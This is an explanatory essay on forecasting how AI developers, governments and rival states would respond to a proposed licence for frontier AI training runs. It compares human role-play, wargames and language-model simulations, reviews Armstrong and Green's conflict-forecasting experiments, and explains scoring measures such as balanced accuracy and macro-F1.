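# Simulating AI Labs and Governments to Forecast Their Reactions to Proposed AI Safety Rules

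## The question, the actors and how a forecast is scored

A policy simulation acts out how the parties to a proposed rule would respond, before anyone adopts it. For AI safety rules, the parties are chiefly the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta), the legislators and officials who would write and enforce the rule, and rival states. A person or a language model plays each party. Armies have used such games since the nineteenth century, mostly to train officers and try out plans. Using them to forecast is more ambitious, and people who study simulations disagree about whether it works.

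The example rule here is a licence for training AI models. Most product rules apply once a product exists, but this one would also apply during training. As Lawfare described the idea while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, developers would register with a government body and follow set practices both when they train a model and when they deploy it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American legislators by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a detailed version. It would require a licence for any training run above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls the total number of operations used to train a model its training compute. Applicants would submit detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Data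 centres and cloud providers running above 10^17 operations a second would need a separate licence and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

A rule's compute threshold determines who has to react to it. Epoch AI, a research group, lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP as of about mid-2025, including models from Saudi Aramco, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms. Only two have a numerical estimate above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models above the lower threshold will also grow every year, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that it will reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

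The closest federal bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses the higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would let developers train models above that threshold without prior approval, but would bar them from releasing those models outside their own custody unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. Lawfare reported that the two senators had earlier backed a licensing regime. Their bill leaves licensing to a recommendation that the energy secretary would send Congress within 360 days of enactment.

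Someone drafting the stricter version would want to foresee at least these reactions:

- public support or opposition, from developers and from politicians
- lobbying for amendments, for instance to raise the threshold or to move the check from training to release
- compliance, in the sense that applications arrive and the shutdown plans in them are real
- evasion, such as a run that stops just short of the line
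- relocation of training runs, or of a whole company, to a country without a licence
- a counter-measure by a rival state, which might subsidise its own developers or court the ones that leave

Some of these would be hard to detect even after they happened. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, often from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also lists 22 other models that it thinks used less than 10^25 operations, though it cannot rule out that they used more. Outsiders would therefore struggle to distinguish a run that stopped at 9 × 10^24 from one that crossed the 10^25 threshold. The data-centre licence also has a gap. A site running continuously at just under 10^17 operations a second needs about 10^8 seconds, or three years, to perform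 10^25 operations. Ten such sites linked together would need four months, and none of their operators would have to ask who the customer was.

People who design such rules already worry that developers will relocate. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states without an internationally certified regime of their own from importing advanced chips. This would leave a departing developer with few places to go, and would also give a rival state much more to react to.

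### Companies, governments and rivals as targets

A frontier developer is probably the easiest of these actors to study. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten in the United States. A handful of people make the major decisions at each, and some of them publish their views at length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, lists five things he wants in American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace at the frontier. He also calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A stand-in for Anthropic could look up most of the company's position on a training licence beforehand. Public essays are weaker evidence of what a company's lobbyists would ask for in private, clause by clause, and one developer's record is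 a poor guide to another's. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

Governments are harder because they seldom decide anything as one person would. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), the classic treatment by the political scientist Graham Allison, explains the American decision to blockade Cuba in three ways. The rational-policy account treats the state as a single mind weighing a strategic problem against its values and capabilities. The organisational account looks at what large agencies can do and the routines they follow. The bureaucratic-politics account treats the decision as the result of manoeuvring among the main players in the leadership group. A game in which one player represents the United States follows the rational-policy account, whether or not its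 designer believes in it.

The bureaucratic account fits Washington in September 2026 better. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, the Speaker of the House signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before a recess that ran past the election, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". Three other senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft would also override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). The designer of a simulation has to choose which of these people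 and bodies to include.

Secrecy makes a rival state even harder to simulate. China's AI policy also comes from several bodies, and a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) tracks the ministries that drive it through the rules they have issued. Those rules are public, but the reasoning behind them mostly is not. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) cites two former State Department analysts who wrote in 2017 that "we know shockingly little" about the men who decide in Beijing, and the Lowy Institute takes the abrupt removal of the foreign minister, Qin Gang, as a sign of how little outsiders can know. Whoever plays China in a game about a training licence is therefore guessing how its leaders think. Events may never correct the guess, since a counter-measure can become public while the reasons for it stay hidden.

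### Forms of simulation

The simplest form is the tabletop exercise, a guided discussion. A facilitator announces that the licence has become law, and participants say what their assigned actor would do as the scenario unfolds. In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides, an adjudicator (a person, a rule set or a model) determines the result of each move, and the players continue from there. If the player for a developer moves its training abroad, the adjudicator might rule that the move delays training by six months, and the player for the government then gets a turn to respond.

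Simulated interaction is narrower and is designed specifically for prediction. People take the parties' roles and interact with each other, and the researcher uses their final decision as the forecast. Here, the roles might be a developer's policy chief and a Senate negotiator bargaining over the threshold.

Language models can play any of these roles. The designer writes a persona, which describes the actor the model should answer as, and may give each actor a separate run of the model, called an actor agent. The agents can answer alone, see one another's answers and revise, or exchange messages over many rounds. The designer can also skip the role-play and ask one model, in a single joint prompt, how all the actors will react. This is hardly a simulation, so it is a useful baseline for judging simulations.

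### Stances, actions and outcomes

A forecast about the licence can concern a stance (whether the company says it is for or against), an action (whether it moves its training runs) or an outcome (whether the bill passes and dangerous runs stop). A forecaster can predict one of these correctly and still get another wrong, as could have happened with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the matter. Cruz wrote that he was working with colleagues on catastrophic risks from AI, yet he had cancelled a committee session on legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, as Stan reported.

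Outcomes are even harder to forecast, because they depend on how the choices of many actors combine. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a simulation could predict every developer's reaction correctly and still get the result wrong by misjudging a few senators. Passage is especially important for licensing, because a robust American regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

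### Scoring

New legislation on AI rarely passes, so a forecaster who always predicts failure will usually be right. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, which introduces a dataset called PolicyCast, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) scanned 82,967 bills from the 114th to the 119th Congress and found 558 with AI titles, of which Congress had enacted 14. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases, is therefore 14/558, or about 2.5%. This figure is rough because the 119th Congress is still sitting, so some of the other 544 bills could still pass, and because a count by title misses AI provisions in larger bills.

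Someone who answers "not enacted" every time gets 544 of the 558 right, an accuracy of 97.5%, and has told the drafter nothing. Balanced accuracy exposes this. It takes the share of each outcome class that the forecaster predicted correctly and averages the shares, so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one:

- bills not enacted: 544 of 544 correct, or 100%
- bills enacted: 0 of 14 correct, or 0%
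- balanced accuracy: (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

A coin would do as well.

Questions about who gains and who loses raise the same problem in a milder form. Suppose that 62 of every 100 parties affected by a set of policies benefit and 38 suffer harm, and that a forecaster says "benefit" each time. Accuracy is 0.62. The usual correction is macro-F1, which rests on two quantities for each class. Precision (P) is the share of the forecaster's predictions of that class that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the class's true members that the forecaster caught. They combine as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes:

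- benefit: P = 0.62 and R = 1, so F1 = 1.24 / 1.62 = 0.77
- harm: no correct predictions, so F1 = 0
- macro-F1: (0.77 + 0) / 2 = 0.38

Le and colleagues report these same two scores, 0.62 and 0.38, for always guessing the more common answer on one of their test sets, so a method that reached 62% accuracy there would have shown no skill.

The two corrections differ in how they treat false alarms. For example, a forecaster might correctly pick 10 of the 14 enacted bills but also wrongly expect 50 others to pass.

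| Forecaster, on the 558 bills | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "not enacted" | 97.5% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Catches 10 of 14, with 50 false alarms | 90.3% | 81% | 0.61 |

The useless forecaster scores higher on plain accuracy. The other forecaster scores very high on balanced accuracy, even though five out of six of its "will pass" predictions were wrong. It scores lower on macro-F1 because of those wrong predictions. Which score matters more depends on the cost of preparing for a law that never passes.

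### Forecasts with an "if"

A simulation of the licence usually assumes that the licence exists, so it produces a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of a reaction if the rule passes. An ordinary forecast gives the chance of that reaction whether or not the rule passes. The two can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 30% chance of moving its training abroad under a licence and a 2% chance without one, and that the licence has a 2.5% chance of passing, as the base rate suggests. The ordinary forecast of relocation is then 0.025 × 0.30 + 0.975 × 0.02, or 2.7%. A drafter who saw only that figure would conclude that relocation was not a concern.

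Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. When the rule fails to pass, nobody learns what would have followed, and at that base rate only two or three of a hundred forecasts about different bills could be scored. Even those could mislead, because rules may pass in unusual circumstances. Solender notes that cross-party lawmaking in Congress tends to revive in crises. If a training licence passed, it might well be after a serious AI accident, when developers might comply with almost anything. Their compliance would then be weak evidence of how they would respond to the same licence in a quiet year. The drafter wants to know what the rule itself changes, which means comparing two worlds that differ only in the rule. A simulation can at least attempt that comparison by running the same scenario with and without the licence.

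People hold roughly four views on whether the staged reactions resemble the real ones. One is that acting out a conflict predicts its outcome, because the outcome depends on moves and replies that no one person can work through in their head. Many people who design wargames think instead that games are useful for finding options and misunderstandings that planners had missed, and that nobody should treat the ending as a forecast. A more recent view is that language models have learned enough about companies and governments to play them, cheaply and hundreds of times over. Others would skip the role-play and predict directly from base rates, similar past cases or a single well-posed question, which they consider more accurate.

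## The case that acting out a conflict predicts its outcome

Forecasting researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green argue that role-play can forecast decisions that come out of a conflict between a few parties, such as whether a union strikes or a government gives in to a protest. They recommend a method called simulated interaction, in which people play the parties and their final decision is the forecast. In experiments on real conflicts, students who played the roles were right about twice as often as students or experts who only thought about the case.

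Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, points out that forecasting a negotiation requires predicting one side's reaction to a proposal, then the other side's reply, then the reply to that, with uncertainty at every stage. In the training licence example, a developer threatens to move its training abroad, a Senate negotiator offers a higher threshold, the developer asks for the check to come at release instead, and the negotiator decides whether the bill is still worth passing. If a forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting each move correctly, given the moves before it, the chance of getting all four right is 0.8^4, or 41%, and over eight moves it falls to 17%. People playing the roles hear the other side's reply instead of having to predict it, so they only have to choose their own next move.

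This doesn't prove the point, because stand-ins can also go wrong at every move. If each one responds as the real actor would 80% of the time, the errors accumulate at the same rate. Acting out a conflict therefore helps only if people are better at responding in a role than at predicting how someone else in that role would respond. Armstrong's reason for expecting this is that real negotiators often depart from what logic recommends, and experts are "probably better at identifying what should happen than what will happen". Armstrong expects the largest gain when two parties are in conflict over a big change, because it lies outside the experts' experience. Requiring a licence to train AI models would be such a change.

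### Running a simulated interaction

Armstrong and Green use much the same procedure throughout:

1. Someone who knows the conflict but has no stake in it describes it in about a page, covering the parties, their goals, their history and the issue they have to settle. For a past conflict, the researcher disguises the names.
2. The researcher lists the decisions the parties might reach, usually three to six of them.
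3. Each player receives one role and reads about it before reading the description. The order matters because people who already know which side they are on interpret the same facts differently.
4. Players on the same side prepare together, then meet the other side and bargain. They may improvise as long as they stay in character.
5. The session ends when they reach a decision or run out of time, generally within an hour or so. Each player then separately marks the listed decision that matches the result. If the group reached none, players mark the one they think would have followed.
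6. The researcher repeats the session with new groups and excludes anyone who correctly identifies the real conflict.

Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, half of them using a second description that a colleague has written independently. The forecast is the share of sessions that end a certain way, so four strikes in five sessions would mean an 80% chance of a strike. This takes little time by the standards of policy research. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, estimated that ten runs take roughly 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description.

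In one of Green's cases, a pay dispute at a hospital, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, whom the two sides had to accept if they had not settled within 30 minutes. Most of the players were students, but two groups consisted of people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators. Those two groups were still arguing after an hour and a half. When Green stopped them and asked what would have happened next, both chose the agreement that the real parties had reached. They count as two correct forecasts, although Green recorded the players' opinions after a long argument, not a decision they had made.

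### Results from eight conflicts

Green's main comparison was with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some game theory textbooks recommend it for predicting what opponents will do. Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent forecasts. Other people, mostly students, forecast the same conflicts by unaided judgement. They read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely, without a formal method. Much of the data on students came from Armstrong's earlier experiments.

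The first study covered six conflicts. Green (2005) dropped one of them, added three others and pooled the results in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. "Chance" is the score from picking a listed decision at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Novices, unaided | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
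|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest: Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan: American football players demand 55% of club revenue | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Distribution Channel: an appliance maker asks supermarkets to sell its goods | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telco Takeover: a telephone company bids for a reluctant smaller one | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
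| Zenith Investment: steel executives argue over building new plants | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Personal Grievance: an employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses Dispute: hospital nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average, each conflict counting equally | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

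Simulated interaction did better than the game theorists in every row. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 2^8, or 0.4%. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for novices. Experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with under five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and the rest 29%.

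Single runs are still wrong nearly four times in ten, so Green also used the most common result for each conflict as a combined forecast. This forecast is correct whenever the right outcome comes up more often than any other, even if most runs miss it. In Telco Takeover, only four runs in ten were right, but no other outcome was as common. The combined forecast was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. It missed Artists Protest, where the Dutch government gave in to the artists and the role-players most often reached a similar but not identical outcome.

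Armstrong wrote in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that he had never seen another method improve accuracy so much in a career going back to 1960. Simulated interaction removed 47% of the game theorists' errors. By comparison, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) reports that combining several forecasts, one of the more important techniques in the field, removes about 12%.

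The football case deserves more weight than ten runs would usually get, because it was a real forecast. Armstrong based the description on reports from 1 February 1982, before the players and the club owners had begun to negotiate. Sixty per cent of the role-plays led to a strike, whereas only 27% of the people who gave an opinion at the time expected one. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed Armstrong's prediction of a strike on 8 July, while an insurance company was selling strike cover on the assumption that a strike was much less likely. The players then went on strike for most of the regular season.

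### Contact Energy

Green's 2002 paper opens with an example of role-play by Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. The government had broken up its monopoly generator by moving some of the assets to Contact in 1996 and splitting the rest into three companies in 1999. Contact wanted to know how everyone would behave in the new wholesale market, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. Their behaviour in the simulations was so different from what they expected to happen in the market that they ignored the results.

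They then turned to game theory. Toby Stevenson, the company's general manager for electricity trading, told Green in an interview that game theory was no help at all, and that the role-play "had already foretold the future". Ignoring the role-play had cost the company money.

This case is one of the closest to forecasting how companies react to a rule, because the government had just redesigned the market they competed in. The players also knew the industry, unlike Green's students. But the evidence is one manager's recollection, and Green doesn't report what the simulations showed or how closely the market followed them. If the role-play had been wrong, the executives would have been right to ignore it and the manager would have had no story to tell. The executives' reaction may be the most useful part, because a simulation is worth paying for when its result differs from what its sponsors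 already believe, and sponsors find those results easiest to dismiss.

### Imagining a role and acting it out

Role-players know more about the roles than people who give opinions do. They also look at the conflict from one side and talk to other people about it. Any of these differences might explain their accuracy, even if the exchange of moves that Armstrong's argument depends on had no effect.

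Armstrong tested the first explanation by giving role descriptions to 48 pairs of people forecasting two of the conflicts, the artists' sit-in and the supermarket deal. The pairs discussed the situation from the decision-makers' point of view and then predicted the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had seen no role descriptions.

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, ran a larger test of the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. In what they call role thinking, a forecaster imagines how each party sees the situation but doesn't act it out. The forecasters were 27 postgraduates at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. Together they made 208 forecasts about nine conflicts.

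- chance: 28%
- naval postgraduates, role thinking: 31%
- students, role thinking: 33%
- groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts: 60%

Imagining every side's view gained three to five points over guessing, and acting the conflict out gained 32. *Role Thinking*, the version published in 2011, concludes that thinking hard about a conflict is not enough to predict its outcome. This is probably the programme's most practical finding for someone drafting an AI rule, because most policy staff already use role thinking when they sit in a meeting and ask how OpenAI or Beijing would see the proposal.

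Knowing more about conflicts in general doesn't seem to help much either. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 unaided forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found both little better than guessing.

One method that doesn't involve role-play, structured analogies, does improve experts' forecasts. Experts list past cases that resemble the current one, rate how similar each is, and report how each ended. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast from those ratings and outcomes. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports that 46% of such forecasts were right across eight conflicts, compared with 32% for unaided experts. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together made no difference to accuracy,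 which is some evidence against the idea that role-players do well merely because several people are discussing the problem.

That 60% is almost the same as the result for simulated interaction, which weakens any claim that acting out a conflict is the only way to forecast it. However, the figure comes only from experts who knew the right kind of case. For the training licence, a former official who had worked on two licensing regimes for dangerous technologies might be one of them. The main practical advantage of simulated interaction for a new kind of rule is that students can act out a conflict even when no such expert exists.

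### The objections of 2002

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published Green's first study with several commentaries. Two of them, by Paul Goodwin and by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. For the 2005 study, Green looked at papers that had used game theory on real conflicts and chose three new conflicts of the types its users seemed to prefer, such as fights over a shared resource or a new competitor's entry into a market. The game theorists' average accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier five conflicts to 39% on the new three, where simulated interaction scored 63%. A weaker form of the objection remains, because the game theorists made only 22 forecasts on the new conflicts and their accuracy ranged from 0% on the takeover to 75% on the Euphrates.

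A related complaint is that Green tested game theorists rather than game theory. Green defined the method as whatever game theorists do when given a practical problem, and later acknowledged that there was no evidence that any of them had built a formal model. Some who declined to take part said that game theory was the wrong tool for the task. One wrote that its practical role was to help people think through a situation. The experiments therefore show that consulting a game theorist for less than an hour is a poor way to forecast a conflict. It is still unknown whether a carefully built model would do better.

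*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's blog summary of George Wright's commentary, includes another objection, from Gary Bolton, that designing a role-play itself requires game theory. This seems too strong, because journalists' reports and a television documentary supplied most of the material for the descriptions. But somebody still has to decide who the parties are and what they can choose, and a bad decision would spoil the results however many times the role-play was run. Wright was more interested in why students did so well. Everyone has experienced quarrels and bargains, and Wright guessed that people see how this experience applies to a strike or a takeover only once they are acting it out. If so, someone who has played half of a conflict should be able to predict the rest, and Wright proposed testing that.

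Armstrong defended the study in a commentary, arguing that the design had favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and had a professional reason to do well, whereas many of the students were simply in class when Green recruited them. Leaving out any one conflict did not change the pattern. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, though. The commentary discloses that much of the data was Armstrong's and that, with the editor's permission, Armstrong had told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green gave reasonable answers to the reviewers' concerns.

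It also recommended removing one of the six original conflicts, and Green did so in 2005. The case is called Panalba, after a drug made by the Upjohn company. American regulators wanted the drug off the market, and Upjohn's board had to choose among five responses, from destroying its stock to fighting the ban by legal and political means. The board chose to fight, as did 76% of the 83 groups that role-played its meeting. None of the groups withdrew the drug. Only 34% of people giving an unaided opinion predicted the board's choice, but 84% of game theorists did. This was the only case in which the game theorists were more accurate than the role-players.

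Armstrong removed Panalba because no regulator took part in the role-play, so the two sides never interacted. That is a fair distinction, and Armstrong had also drawn it in 2001, but still counted Panalba in the average then, where it favored role-playing over unaided opinion. Putting Panalba back into Green's table would raise the game theorists from 31% to 37% and the role-players from 62% to 63%, so the overall ranking doesn't depend on it.

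In Panalba, a company's board decides how to respond to a safety regulator, which is about as close as these experiments come to a frontier developer facing a licence. The role-players predicted the company's choice well without meeting the other side. Discussion within the board may have mattered most. When other researchers asked 44 people to play a board member who sends in a vote without attending, 39% voted to withdraw the drug, but when people met as a board, no board withdrew it. The game theorists' success also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a company with a profitable product and a regulator to fight will usually act in its financial interest. In such a case, role-play may add little to working out which choice is most profitable.

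In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to the commentators that none of their concerns threatened the conclusion. Green also called for the study of more conflicts and invited advocates of game theory to repeat the research.

### Weak points in the evidence

Simulated interaction beat the students' unaided judgement by an average of 31 points across eight conflicts. That is a small sample, but its size is not the main difficulty. Treating the conflicts as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 45 points. The accuracy of the combined forecasts is less certain, because seven right out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

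But nobody chose the conflicts at random. Armstrong warned in 2001 that researchers who choose past cases may favour ones that would surprise an expert, and the table shows signs of this. On the three conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work (the artists, the football players and the supermarket deal), unaided students averaged 11%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. People do that badly only when the outcome contradicts what most of them expect. On the five conflicts that Green added, the students averaged 43%, well above chance.

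| Source of the conflicts | Chance | Novices, unaided | Simulated interaction | Lead over novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's three | 25 | 11 | 55 | 44 points |
| Green's five | 30 | 43 | 66 | 23 points |

Armstrong and Green both checked for such a bias by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones, and found that role-play removed a similar share of the errors in each group. The two rows also differ less by that measure, with 49% of errors removed in one and 41% in the other. Still, for a drafter facing a new conflict, role-play would probably improve on unaided judgement by closer to 20 points than 40.

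The lists of options are a separate reason for doubt, because Green or Armstrong drew up the lists for six of the eight conflicts after the conflict was over, which guarantees that they include something close to the right answer. A person forecasting reactions to a licence has no such guarantee. Their list might offer "comply", "lobby" and "relocate", while the developer splits its training run between two subsidiaries. But simulated interaction scored 60% for the football players and 82% for the nurses, the two conflicts whose lists existed beforehand, so the method's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on lists written in hindsight.

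Even a list of options compiled after a conflict could fit the outcome badly. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and for three conflicts (the nurses, the pay grade and the Euphrates) most of the raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Those three include the two highest scores in the table. Without them, the average for simulated interaction falls to 53%. But the novices fall to 19% and the game theorists to 16%, so generous marking cannot account for the lead.

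Almost all of this evidence also comes from the same two people. In 2005 Green found no research but their own that compared reasonable methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts, and the later work on role thinking and analogies is theirs too. Both had a hypothesis they wanted to confirm, and the person briefing the players often knew how the conflict had ended. An independent team could remove that worry by having someone who didn't know the outcome run the sessions. Language models could now play all the roles at little cost, but these eight conflicts would be a poor test of them. Green put the descriptions online more than twenty years ago and the papers report the outcomes, so a model may have seen both in training, a problem called contamination. Avoiding it would require new conflicts, preferably ones still undecided.

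Armstrong points out that role-play works best with two parties and that its advantage seems to disappear when there are many. This is the limit that matters most for AI rules. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia staged mock conventions to predict whom the party out of office would nominate for president, with players representing the states, interest groups and politicians. Through 1984 they got 13 of 18 right. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, however, the conventions did no better than the polls, with each correctly picking the nominee eight times.

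Armstrong's and Green's results support acting out small parts of the negotiation over a training licence bill, such as one developer's policy chief and one Senate negotiator bargaining over the compute threshold, repeated ten times with a list of possible deals written beforehand. The full negotiation involves at least five developers, both chambers of Congress, the White House, several states and China. Nothing in those results suggests that simulating all of them together would forecast what happens to the bill.

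## The case that wargames explore rather than forecast

Most professional wargamers would not use wargames to forecast, as Armstrong and Green use role-play. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes wargames as "not predictive". A game can illustrate that something is plausible, but not that it is probable. On this view, a game about a training licence might show that a developer could split one large run between two subsidiaries, without showing how likely any developer is to try it.

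### One path among many

Organisations play most of their wargames only once. Players who face the same situation again make different choices, and dice add further variation, so a single play follows only one of many possible paths. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a class at the US Naval War College in which a small Red force (the enemy, by convention) badly damaged a larger Blue fleet. Red scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, yet it hit five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000. A student who treated the result as typical would have drawn a false conclusion about the two fleets.

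Victories mislead for the same reason. Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, argued on a panel covered by Seapower (2023) that a winner has found one possible route to success, which works only if every later choice fits it. He thinks a defeat is more useful because it shows the losers how their systems will fail.

Suppose a licence game is played once, and the player representing a developer moves the developer's training abroad. A 95% confidence interval for how often this would happen in repeated plays runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it happened in all ten of ten plays, the lower end would rise to 69%. The objection is therefore to playing only once, and Armstrong and Green's ten short sessions already avoid this problem. The Ministry accepts that several games with different players or starting conditions support firmer conclusions.

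Repeating a game only measures what happens in the game, though. Peter Perla, whose book *The Art of Wargaming* is a standard text at American military schools, makes this point in a paper for a working group of the Military Operations Research Society. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) includes the paper with the group's report. Perla writes that if plays of a game keep diverging, the game is an unreliable predictor but can still show which factors matter. If they keep agreeing, analysts must still find out why and check that the same causes exist outside the game.

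### What the design puts in

Players take more risks than real commanders, according to Rubel, because nobody dies, no subordinates complain, and nothing follows the last move. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost amphibious groups that they had left in exposed positions. Adjudicators also distort the results. In what Rubel calls a freely assessed game, they don't follow fixed rules, and they may choose battle results that lead to the situation they think the sponsor needs to study next. Such a game can expose defects in a plan, but it cannot show who would win.

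Rubel saw this happen in 2000, at the Naval War College's annual Global War Game. Blue had to decide very quickly to avoid heavy losses, and a small group of experts played its national leadership. The game's directors pressed the group to do so, which let the commanders below it strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The official report credited the speed of networked command. Rubel thought the result was no evidence of that speed, because no real government would have decided so quickly. A licence game in which two aides play Congress and have to finish by four o'clock would have the same flaw and make the bill look much easier to amend than it is.

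### Finding what nobody had listed

If a game's ending is so uninformative, the game must be useful for some other reason. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known one in an essay for a 1987 book on managing nuclear forces. He wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Thomas Schelling*, 2020). An opponent who wants to win will think of some of them.

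The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which worked on protecting convoys from 1942 to 1945, is a good example. Its players commanded escort ships and watched through a screen that hid most of the game, including the submarines' tracks. The first games suggested that U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships to fire, whereas the Navy had assumed they fired from outside the convoy. The UK Ministry of Defence records that this finding was correct.

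Other discoveries need no forecast. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that federal help would come only after a formal request. Anyone could have confirmed this by reading the law. A licence game might similarly reveal that no official has the power to enter a data centre, and the drafter could check this without trusting the game.

Many practitioners value the effect on the players even more. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) argues that games can make participants better able to face real challenges as decision-makers. But Yuna Huh Wong and Garrett Heath, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, find "little to no empirical research" showing that wargames promote learning, creative thinking or problem solving (quoted in Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames*). This claimed benefit has therefore had less experimental testing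 than the claim that role-play predicts decisions, which Green tested on eight conflicts.

### Five games and what followed

Wargamers have mostly relied on history instead. The famous cases are hard to interpret because a game can be right about events but wrong about an opponent's decisions, and its sponsors may not believe either result.

Between 1919 and 1941, officers at the US Naval War College played out a war with Japan hundreds of times, ending each year with a month-long "Big Game". The games repeatedly indicated that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need bases in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands. Many officers wanted to sail straight from Hawaii to the Philippines, and Rubel reports that the Navy took years to give up the idea. The historian Norman Friedman, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, writes that comments on the 1933 Big Game led the head of the Navy to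 revise the plan into the one the Navy carried out from 1943 to 1945. The games probably had more influence because the players were serving officers and the college then belonged to the office that ran the Navy.

In a speech that the UK Ministry of Defence dates to 1950, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks, which were an opponent's decision. This was generous to the college, but Hot Air's *The games the Marine Corps plays* (2023) lists other things the games had missed, including faulty American torpedoes and Japanese pilots and aircraft that were better than the American ones.

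Nimitz also said that so little was surprising because so many people had already fought the war in games, in so many different ways. Hundreds of games that together cover almost everything will include whatever happens. In forecast-scoring terms, their recall is high, but their precision could be very low, since an officer in 1939 could not know which of the imagined wars was coming. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's wargaming department, also writing for the Hoover Institution, concludes that the games succeeded as experience and not as prediction, since the college's graduates won a war "fundamentally different from what they had anticipated".

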